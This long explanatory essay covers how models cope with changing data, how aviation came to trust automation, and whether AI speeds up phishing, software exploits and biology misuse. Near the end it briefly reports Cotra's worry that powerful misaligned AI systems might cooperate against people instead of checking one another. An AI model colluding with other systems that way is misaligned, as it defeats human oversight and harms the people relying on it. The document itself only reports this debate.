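Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and the same formulas fit an imaginary loan. Suppose that 70% of a bank's riskier applicants would default if its predictions had no effect. The bank predicts a default rate of 50% + θ, and its interest rates push the true rate to

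50% + μ + ε × θ

where μ is 20 percentage points and ε, the strength of the reaction, is 0.2. A model trained on old loans sets θ to 20 points and predicts 70%. Acting on that prediction raises defaults to 74%. The bank retrains, predicts 74%, and defaults rise to 74.8%. After a few more rounds θ settles at μ/(1 − ε), or 25 points, and the prediction of 75% comes true. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

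A stable model is not always the most accurate one. The squared error is lowest when θ is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 33 points. The bank then predicts 83%, and about 77% of these applicants default. Outcomes are easier to predict the further they are from fifty-fifty, so the bank lowers its error by making its borrowers worse off.

Retraining settles if people react weakly enough to the model and the loss function is well behaved. Otherwise it may never settle. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges on the model with the highest error. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of continuously learning algorithms also reaches stability. These results measure time in rounds of learning, and for a bank each round can take years.

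In medicine, a correct alert may look like a false alarm because treatment can prevent the predicted outcome, as it did for many pneumonia patients with asthma. Davis and colleagues list learning from such feedback as an open problem.

### A stock that stops growing

Suppose a system receives a million useful cases a month, and each stays relevant for six months on average. The stock of useful cases grows until as many expire each month as arrive:

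stock = monthly arrivals × average useful life = 1 million × 6 = 6 million

If a constant share of the remaining cases expires each month, the number of useful cases after t months is 6 million × (1 − e^(−t/6)). It reaches 5.2 million after one year and 5.9 million after two. Another decade of service adds only 0.1 million, so a new competitor receiving cases at the same rate would almost catch up within two years.

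The expiry of old cases also limits how reliable a system can be shown to be. By the rule of three, six million cases without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about one in two million. If old cases expire as fast as new ones arrive, running the system longer can't establish a lower rate. Establishing a rate ten times lower would require new cases to arrive ten times as fast or to stay relevant ten times as long.

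Late outcomes shrink the stock further, because a developer can't learn from a case until its outcome arrives. With a delay of d months, the stock levels off at 6 million × e^(−d/6):

| Wait for the outcome | Useful stock |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 million |
| 10 days | 5.7 million |
| 6 months | 2.2 million |
| 2 years | 0.1 million |

Slow feedback does the most damage where conditions also change quickly.

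Some data ages slowly. In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on Reddit posts from different periods. For predicting the next word, 100 megabytes of seven-year-old text was about as useful as 50 megabytes of current text. They also proved that even an unlimited amount of outdated data can be only as useful as a limited amount of current data, and that adding old data can make a model less accurate. The stock model leaves out this last effect because old cases simply drop out of it.

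### New codes for the same patients

In 2008 a Boston hospital replaced its record system, and the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) tested models that predicted deaths in the hospital's intensive care unit. The AUC of one type of model fell by as much as 0.29, even though the researchers retrained it every year on all earlier records. The old records were still useful when the researchers grouped the codes by clinical meaning, so that both codes for heart rate counted as the same measurement, and the largest fall was then 0.06.

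American hospitals changed their diagnosis codes in October 2015. Lee, Yin and Zhang trained models on data up to 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke (*Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, 2023). The models' accuracy declined gradually, then dropped sharply between October and December 2015, even though the researchers had converted the old codes to the new system. Giving more weight to earlier patients whose records resembled the new ones helped only slightly.

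Model performance often declines over time, but not always. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance worsened over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets from several fields. But the performance of a model that predicts readmissions at Vanderbilt held steady from 2018 to early 2022. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* found that the effect of time varied between clinical tasks and was largest for sepsis. This may be another reason Epic's first model performed poorly.

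### Criminals who adapt

Fraudsters have a reason to make a fraud detector's past experience obsolete. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) distinguishes the gradual drift that fraudsters cause by changing tactics from the sudden drift that follows a change to the shopping platform. A developer who confuses the two may mistake the effects of a redesigned checkout page for a rise in fraud.

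Confirmation also takes time. Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues measured the delay in a real payment system in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022). Only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within seven to ten days. Customers reported some frauds weeks later. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) notes that honest payments take even longer to confirm, because a bank usually has to wait until the dispute period ends.

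Some outcomes are never observed. If a bank rejects a payment, it may never learn whether the customer was honest, which is the problem of selective labels again. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) lists random audits as one way to obtain missing labels. A bank could investigate a random sample of the payments it rejects, or let a few small ones through and accept some losses.

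Nguyen and colleagues used the delay to improve fraud detection. More than 90% of defrauded cards had another transaction within a day, often because thieves use a stolen card several times in quick succession. A model that also used these later payments detected fraud better than one that used only earlier ones. It can't stop the first theft, but it can help investigators decide which cards to check next.

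### Signals that other investors copy

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff studied 97 signals that academic papers had found to predict which stocks would do well. For each signal, they simulated buying the 20% of stocks it predicted would do best and betting against the 20% it predicted would do worst.

| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
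| Data used in the original study | 0.58% |
| After that data ended, before publication | 0.40% |
| After publication | 0.26% |

McLean and Pontiff compared each signal's returns with its own earlier record and found that they were 26% lower before publication and 58% lower afterwards. Overfitting can explain at most about 26 points of the decline, since some investors had probably read drafts and begun trading before publication. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned from the published papers. Returns fell less for signals that relied on costly-to-trade stocks, which fits that explanation.

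Later work supports parts of this account. Chen and Zimmermann (2022) reproduced 98% of the 161 signals whose original results were clearly significant, so mistakes in the original calculations explain little of the decline. Jacobs and Müller (2020) tested 241 signals in 39 countries and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Publication alone evidently doesn't destroy a signal; enough investors also have to find it worth trading on. A signal that an AI found privately might last longer.

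### Can retraining keep pace?

Adversaries also supply new experience, which helps a bank if it can learn faster than they change tactics. A fraudster has to use a trick repeatedly to make much money from it, and most victims eventually complain. Suppose a trick works for 60 days against an unchanged detector, and the bank needs ten days to confirm the first cases and one more to retrain. The updated detector is then in use for the last 49 of the 60 days. If criminals change tactics every week, an update that takes 11 days always comes too late.

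Retraining can recover a great deal. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared several approaches in 3,933 runs and measured accuracy after conditions had changed:

| Data | Never retrained | Retrained on a schedule | Updated after every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusions | 29% | 84% | 96% |
| Loan defaults | 49% | 70% | 72% |

The figures for continuous updating are optimistic, because Dasari assumed that every outcome was known immediately, while a lender would have to wait months or years. Dasari also added artificial changes to the real data, which probably exaggerated how much performance declined in the models that were never retrained.

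Retraining on a schedule worked better than waiting for signs of trouble when conditions changed suddenly or gradually. A rule that retrained whenever errors rose used most of its limited budget on random fluctuations before the real change came, while a statistical detector often missed gradual change. But *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025), which used data from seven Toronto hospitals, found that updating after a detected shift worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best results came from updating every 120 days on the latest 60 days of data. Longer training periods made the model forget or overfit.

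The size of the benefit in Toronto is doubtful. The paper reports an AUC gain of 0.44 over an unchanged model during the pandemic. AUC cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. Yet the study's basic model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main groups of diagnoses.

*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the best retraining interval depends on the cost of retraining and the cost of mistakes. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested this on 1.35 million loans. Retraining every year gave an AUC of 0.661, while retraining once and recalibrating twice gave 0.641 at about 73% lower cost. Recalibrating adjusts the predicted probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers. They assumed that a lender knows each year's defaults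 in time for the next update, but many loans are still running by then.

### Detecting change before outcomes arrive

When outcomes arrive late, a developer can monitor the model's inputs for changes. Subasri and colleagues ran new patients' data through a model trained on earlier patients and tested whether the pattern of its predictions had changed, which doesn't require knowing who later died. Using a 14-day moving window, they detected a shift in April 2020, during Toronto's first wave of Covid.

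In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) grouped twelve years of hospital records by how similar the data were. The years before and after a change in diagnosis codes formed separate groups, and the performance of models that predicted deaths split in much the same way. Because the records included only one big change, this is weak evidence that the method would detect a subtle one.

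Monitoring inputs for changes can also raise false alarms. Dasari found that 190 of 428 recorded features had shifted in a set of card payments, but the fraud model did not consistently get worse. Missing a real problem is more dangerous, and monitoring only the inputs may miss one when the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes. In *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026), retraining triggered by changes in the data nearly matched daily retraining on financial and web-traffic data, with far fewer updates. It did much worse on heart recordings, where the link between signals and diagnoses had changed.

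### How long does driving experience last?

Knowledge of physical regularities stays useful longest. Wet roads will still lengthen braking distances in 2040, and a very fast heartbeat will still be a bad sign in intensive care. Knowledge of record codes is useful until somebody replaces the software. Knowledge of prices and criminal tactics can go out of date within months, because other people gain by making it obsolete.

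Driving depends mostly on experience that stays useful for a long time. The average car on American roads is more than twelve years old, so the mix of vehicles changes slowly, although rental scooters spread through many cities within about a year of their arrival in 2017. New hardware can immediately make a company's own recordings less useful. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, while the previous one had 29. The same streets now produce different images, so Waymo has to convert old recordings or collect new ones. Its world model may help convert them.

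Whether Waymo could pass RAND's test, which requires 275 million miles without a death, depends partly on how long each mile stays relevant. At 4 million driverless miles a week, Waymo's total of relevant miles would level off at about 208 million if each mile stayed relevant for a year on average, so it could never pass at its present size. If each mile stayed relevant for five years on average, the total would level off at about a billion. Growing to 20,000 cars would raise either total more than fourfold. How long a mile stays relevant also depends on how much each software update changes the car.

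So far there is little sign that Waymo's past driving experience is becoming less useful. But Waymo has driven most of its miles recently and keeps updating its software, so its record does not show how long its cars would stay safe without updates.

The behaviour of other road users may change more than the roads do. Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians who know a car will always yield can step in front of it with little fear. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A company can respond to such tricks quickly because they are common and easy to see, but making the car less cautious could endanger other people. Most drivers still meet a driverless car only occasionally and have had little reason to learn how it behaves. The way people act around Waymo's 4,500 cars today may be a poor guide to how they will treat a fleet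 ten times as large.

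## How did aviation come to trust automation?

Experience with aircraft stays useful for decades because aircraft and the air they fly through change slowly. Regulators have relied on that experience to let machines do dangerous work, such as landing in fog, that nobody could have proved safe by testing.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classes a failure of an airliner's systems as catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It requires every such failure to be "extremely improbable", which means about one per billion flight hours or fewer, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

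British regulators worked out this number in the 1960s for Concorde. Severe accidents then happened about once per million flight hours, and the regulators estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. Adding up every possible hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure and gave each an equal share:

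(10⁻⁶ × 0.1) / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target is therefore a rough limit on how often a failure may occur. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed to meet it have been acceptably safe, but warns that a low calculated probability is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

No airline could fly enough hours to confirm a failure rate below one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, that would take three billion hours without a failure. If a manufacturer sold 5,000 aircraft and each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the fleet would fly 450 million hours, less than a sixth of what is needed.

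### Why testing cannot show it

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. If 10,000 copies ran day and night, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

They also examined two apparent shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, removing six bugs had cut one program's failures to 0.08% of inputs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

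Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once per 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, a given pair fails together about once per 10 billion hours. But programmers on different teams may make the same mistakes. If the true rate of joint failures were one per 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

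### What took the place of testing

Aircraft designers assume that any single part may fail during a flight, however reliable it is, and they must ensure that no such failure is catastrophic. They add backups and keep them physically apart. Two channels that each fail once per 100,000 hours easily meet the target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours if their failures are independent. But if one failure in a thousand disables both channels, these shared failures alone occur once per 100 million hours, ten times more often than the target allows.

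Engineers therefore spend much of the analysis looking for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or a fire. They start from each part to see what its failure would do, and from each disaster to find the combinations of failures that could cause it. They also look for backups that can break without anyone noticing. If a backup fails once per 100,000 hours and mechanics check it every 100 hours, it will be broken about 0.05% of the time.

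Software doesn't wear out, so failure rates for parts don't measure its bugs. Regulators instead control how developers write it. The standard DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. At level A, developers have to trace the code to written requirements and test every condition that affects a decision in it. This work doesn't produce a failure rate. The standard gives no guidance on predicting one because the available methods did not inspire confidence, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

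Fatal accidents per flight fell several-fold while software spread through aircraft, even though Butler and Finelli had warned that without a major change in methods, disasters were "almost certain to occur with increasing frequency". Their arithmetic is still right, so careful development evidently works much better than anyone can prove in advance.

### Landing in fog

Limits on the use of automatic landing let airlines gain experience while the risk was low. In June 1965 a British Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. Regulators then approved the aircraft for worse and worse visibility. The thresholds below come from later international definitions. The decision height is the height at which pilots must climb away if they can't see enough to land.

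| Category | Decision height | Visibility along the runway | Trident approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | 100 feet | at least 300 metres | 1968 |
| IIIA | below 100 feet, or none | at least 175 metres | 1972 |
| IIIB | below 50 feet, or none | at least 50 metres | 1975 |

British regulators wanted no more than one fatal accident per 10 million automatic landings. Proving that directly would have taken 30 million landings. The makers of the Trident airliner gave it three autopilot channels, so that two could override a faulty one. They could also measure where each aircraft touched down. Long before any aircraft missed the safe zone, the spread of those positions helped them estimate how often that would happen.

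Pilots practised automatic landings in clear weather, when they could see the runway and take over. Those landings were good evidence of how the system would perform in fog, because fog blocks the pilots' view but hardly affects the radio signals that guide the autopilot. Supervised driving is weaker evidence of how driverless cars will perform, since fog that blocks a driver's view also impairs a car's cameras. Automatic landing also took place in a much simpler setting than city driving, with approved runways, trained crews and controllers who kept other traffic away.

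### Two engines over the ocean

From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their speed on one engine. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines of that time, and regulators relaxed the limit in steps under a system called ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations). An airline normally needed about a year of experience under the 120-minute limit before it could move to 180 minutes.

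If each engine shuts down λ times per hour and the nearest airport is t hours away, the chance per flight hour of losing both engines is about

2 × λ × (λ × t)

The table applies this to the highest shutdown rates that current US rules accept for each limit:

| Time from an airport | Allowed in the US from | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Double failures per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
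| 120 minutes | 1985 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| Over 180 (here 240) | 2007 | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The last column overstates the risk from independent failures because it assumes the aircraft is at its furthest point throughout the flight. Double failures would have taken too long to accumulate, so regulators could count only single ones. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, five million hours would produce about 100 shutdowns, enough to estimate the rate to within 20%.

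The calculation fails if one mistake can stop both engines. In 1983 mechanics left oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three lost oil, and the crew got back to Miami only because they restarted one. ETOPS rules therefore restrict having one mechanic do the same work on both engines during a maintenance visit.

Regulators did not have to repeat the slow steps for every new aircraft. In 1995 the FAA allowed the Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from an airport as soon as it entered service, after an unusually demanding test programme. European regulators initially allowed it only 120 minutes, but in 2014 they approved the Airbus A350 for up to 370 minutes before its first commercial flight. By then, decades of engine data had made ground tests and analysis more credible.

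### What Boeing assumed about the 737 MAX

The FAA lets manufacturers cite service experience with comparable equipment if they show that it applies to the new design. Experience with an earlier aircraft misled Boeing on the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. Boeing certified the plane as a new version of a 1960s design. Its larger engines changed how it handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

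MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", well below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and use a procedure they knew from earlier 737s. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that could fail because of a single faulty sensor.

In October 2018, a false sensor reading made MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air jet until it crashed, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 more the following March. American investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The crews in both crashes had to deal with several warnings at once.

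After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. The agency had told pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, but the second crash came before the software was ready. Regulators then grounded the MAX, and the US grounding lasted 20 months. The repaired MCAS compares readings from two sensors.

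The MAX had made only about half a million flights when it was grounded. Real use exposed the false assumption quickly, but 346 people died. People had misjudged how bad a failure would be, and no calculation of failure rates could correct that. Congress later told the FAA to require clearer documents on such matters, and the FAA's 2024 guidance covers how failures occur and how quickly pilots respond to them.

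### Learning from events that are not accidents

Airlines learn from many events besides crashes. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. People who report an unintentional violation usually avoid a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports. Under international rules, the purpose of an official accident investigation is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. The countries that designed and built the aircraft can take part.

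Near misses speed up learning because they are more common than crashes. If a confusing procedure causes a crash once in 10 million flights but a near miss once in 100,000, reports of near misses can reveal the problem a hundred times sooner. Since reporting is voluntary, the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens.

A report also has to contain the important facts. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and its crew regained control by switching off the electric trim. They reported some of the warnings but not that they had switched off the trim, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

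Narayanan and Kapoor foresee a privacy problem for AI. Aviation reduced the same problem by giving reports to a neutral body that protects the people who send them. AI developers could do this too without waiting for better technology.

### Do these methods work for machine learning?

Conventional flight software does what its written requirements specify, but a neural network learns much of its behaviour from examples. This undermines the usual checks, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Engineers cannot trace any one of a network's millions of parameters to a requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have exercised is also useless, because a single input can exercise every neuron.

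Redundancy may also help less, because two networks trained on similar images could fail on the same unusual scene, much as separate teams of programmers made the same mistakes.

Constant change in a model is easier to avoid. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft electronics, says his company trains its models on the ground and then freezes them, so the same input always gives the same output (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). Freezing a model keeps its test results valid, but if the model misreads a certain cloud, it will misread that cloud every time.

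Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses machine learning in its automation only for navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby told the same panel that separate hardware and software should detect a failed model, alert the pilot and switch to a safe mode. This resembles the small monitors that Jackson and colleagues proposed for cars. The approach works only where a simpler system can detect that the model is wrong.

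The aviation analogy therefore works best for a narrow, frozen model with a conventional backup. It works poorly for a general assistant, because nobody can list all the tasks it will be given or say how bad each possible failure would be.

### Where the regulators stand in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing general rules before approving many products. It sorts AI systems by how much they do without people:

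| EASA level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Helps a person gather information or decide |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human involvement |

EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover levels 1 and 2, and systems that learn from data, but not yet reinforcement learning or generative AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance on level 3 and reinforcement learning.

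EASA is starting with strict limits on machine learning. It will not accept machine learning in components at levels A or B, the two most critical, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that certified systems may not learn during operation and that developers must update them through controlled, documented changes.

The FAA is starting with individual applications. Its main test case is a small Collins network that suggests an efficient cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, so the software is at level D, the lowest level with any effect on safety. Collins chose it to try out the approval process, which Ford says took more than a year of work with the FAA. Collins and the FAA agreed on what evidence would satisfy the regulations, but that agreement does not amount to approval of a finished product.

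A joint American and European standard was due in mid-2026, but Bezzecchi and colleagues say its first edition would cover only levels C and D, because the committee had not agreed on A or B. The FAA also objected that the draft focused on how developers build a model and included too little on how the finished model performs. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that FAA and EASA leaders now plan regular reviews of how to certify new technology.

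Products have taken longer than their makers hoped. Daedalean, a Swiss company, planned 2023 certification for a camera system that spots other aircraft, and planned to have a version that could land an aircraft in an emergency in 2024. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, later gave early 2025 as the expected date for the aircraft-spotting system alone. EASA had expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but when EASA (2026) described its AI work to other regulators in September, it listed guidance, proposals and research, and no approved system.

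This delay comes partly from the need for regulators' consent and partly from the need to prove safety. Software that recommends a cruising altitude could hardly cause a crash, so it took a year of paperwork more because the technology was unfamiliar than because it was dangerous. Regulators have a better reason to wait at levels A and B, because they do not yet have a substitute for the traceable requirements that made conventional software acceptable.

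### Emergency automatic landing

Some light aircraft can land themselves if the pilot collapses, using conventional automation rather than machine learning. The FAA first certified Garmin's Autoland in 2020. After a passenger presses a button, the system chooses an airport, sends updates to controllers, lands and stops the engine. It was first used from start to finish in a real emergency in December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots were conscious and chose to leave it in control.

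Such a system can be far less reliable than an airliner's controls and still be useful, because it normally takes over when the plane would otherwise crash. If a lone pilot became incapacitated once per million flight hours and the system failed in one landing out of 100, a crash would follow only once per 100 million hours. By the rule of three, about 300 test landings without a failure would support that 1% figure, at least for the conditions tested. The manufacturer would also have to show that the system almost never takes control from a healthy pilot by mistake, and that the pilot can switch it off if it does.

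## Does the limit also slow harmful uses?

Autoland can be useful even if it fails in one landing out of 100. Many criminals can manage with far less reliable tools, because an attacker who can easily try again needs only one success, while a service has to work nearly every time.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

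1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance of at least one. This is the rule of three applied to successes instead of failures.

### When retrying doesn't help

Attempts are often not independent. Suppose an attack method has a 50% chance of failing against everyone, perhaps because security software already recognises it, and otherwise succeeds in 2% of attempts. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 300 attempts give only a 50% chance of any success, and further attempts hardly raise it.

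The risk of arrest can also limit an attacker's retries. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of arrest, even an attacker who never gives up has only about a one in six chance of succeeding before being arrested.

Many attacks have several stages. If each of three stages succeeds 10% of the time and every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the attacker needs 1,000 tries on average to complete all three, compared with about 30 if they can retry each stage separately. Layers of defence therefore help most when a failed attempt at any layer alerts the defender, who can then shut the attacker out.

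Even if each attacker gets only one attempt, society faces many attempts. If 300 groups each have an independent 1% chance of success, there is again a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. AI could therefore increase the danger by enabling more people to try, even if it made none of them more likely to succeed.

### The first dangerous use

In a 2025 conversation with Narayanan, Cotra accepted that AI may take a long time to replace the last human job, because fields such as medicine and law adopt new technology cautiously. But she was more concerned with where the first explosive consequences would appear. Regulation and customers' preferences restrain helpful uses but do little about illegitimate ones. If one early misuse could be disastrous, the average pace of adoption is a poor guide to the danger.

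Narayanan replied that defenders can use AI too. He thinks people overlook layered defences and automated scanning by defenders when they make the common argument that attackers have the advantage because they can automatically probe a million points and need only one weakness. He would like regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, similar to one that DARPA ran until 2016, in which the defending systems had to respond within seconds.

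He also expects warning signs to appear gradually. If weak models spread first, society can build an "immune system" against small versions of a problem before it faces large ones. He said that if cybersecurity shifted in attackers' favour as AI improved, he would be convinced that some capabilities might be too dangerous to develop, at least for a time. In April 2025 he saw no such shift. Cotra was less confident in defence, partly because powerful misaligned systems might cooperate against people instead of keeping one another in check.

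Cotra and Narayanan agreed that the world is badly prepared for pandemics. Cotra asked what Narayanan would do if a trial showed that AI could guide high-school students through making smallpox. He preferred tighter controls on materials to a pause in AI development, but accepted that some kind of pause could be justified if the evidence was compelling and it would keep the capability from attackers.

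That last condition is hard to meet, because anyone can download open models. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that recent open models perform about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Restricting closed models may therefore give defenders extra months to prepare, but probably not years.

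### Fraud

Phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or sending money, are easy to retry because the sender loses almost nothing when one fails. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They therefore put more trust in defences that work whoever wrote the message, such as email filters, browser warnings and staff training. Filters also make the attempts less independent, because recognising one campaign can block thousands of its messages.

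Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested phishing on 101 volunteers in 2024. Personalised emails that AI produced automatically got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same share as emails by human experts. Generic messages got 12%. The groups were small, and the study measured clicks, not thefts. But the result suggests that AI can make personalised messages almost as cheap as generic ones, so criminals can send many more convincing messages. They can also repeat a new trick during the days a bank takes to confirm it.

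The amount of fraud AI has added is difficult to estimate. Many victims never report their losses, and a well-written message could have come from either a person or a model.

### Software flaws in 2026

Cybersecurity has better records. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year (Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck says most of the 2026 flaws were found with AI.

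According to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), attackers exploited 1.4% of flaws in the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier, which seems to favour Narayanan. But the number of exploited flaws matters more than the share, because a smaller share of a much larger total can still mean more flaws. VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in those six months, about 12% more than the 2025 average of 442 per half-year, based on the 884 it added to its list that year (VulnCheck, 2026). Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, warns against dividing exploited flaws by recorded ones, since the recorded total has grown partly because more organisations can now register flaws.

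Up to June, exploitation grew much more slowly than discovery. It is too early to judge the rest of the year, because VulnCheck's figures imply that only about 35,000 of the flaws were public by the end of June, and attackers have had little time to use the others. Flaws found with AI have not been unusually dangerous so far. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) reports that a VulnCheck researcher concluded that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

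But Rapid7 (2026), a security company, reports that the number of serious flaws exploited more than doubled in 2025 and that attackers now strike within days of a flaw's disclosure. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) summarises an annual study of data breaches, in which the median time to patch a flaw rose from 32 to 43 days and 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. If attackers begin five days after disclosure, an organisation that takes the median time to patch is exposed to attack for more than five weeks.

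Fixing software flaws probably lags behind finding them partly because mistakes in a fix do more damage. A false report wastes an engineer's time, but a bad update can stop a business from operating. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Organisations therefore have good reason to test patches before installing them. An attacker whose attempt fails can try another target, so the need for reliability slows attackers less than defenders.

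Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws, shows how large the backlog can become. In its report for the first half of 2026, VulnCheck counted only 126 published flaws from more than 23,000 findings, and Cornelißen puts the published total at 442 by 9 November. The other findings may include duplicates, false alarms and flaws waiting for a fix. But defenders don't have to fix everything at once. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends prioritizing flaws by evidence of exploitation, which systems are exposed and the likely damage to the business.

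Attackers also need reliability when an opportunity is scarce. A secret flaw is much less useful once defenders notice it, so a clumsy first attempt can waste the opportunity. In May 2026 Google reported the first case it had found of criminals using an attack tool, apparently developed with AI, for a flaw that the software's makers did not know about. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says that the criminals planned a large attack, which Google may have prevented by finding the tool first. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably interfered with their use of the tool. The software's makers have since issued a patch.

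Narayanan was right that defenders would automate their searches for flaws. But finding a flaw makes nobody safer until someone installs the fix, and attackers can also read about published flaws.

### Harms that are hard to retry

Retrying is much harder with biological weapons than with phishing. Materials can be expensive and hard to get, the work takes physical skill, and each attempt may attract attention. Unreliable AI advice should therefore hinder attackers more.

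In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks chosen to model work that could be misused. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

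The AI group did get somewhat further on intermediate steps. A later analysis of all tasks combined estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely but does not rule out a moderate one. An earlier pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), made a similar comparison but was too small to settle the question.

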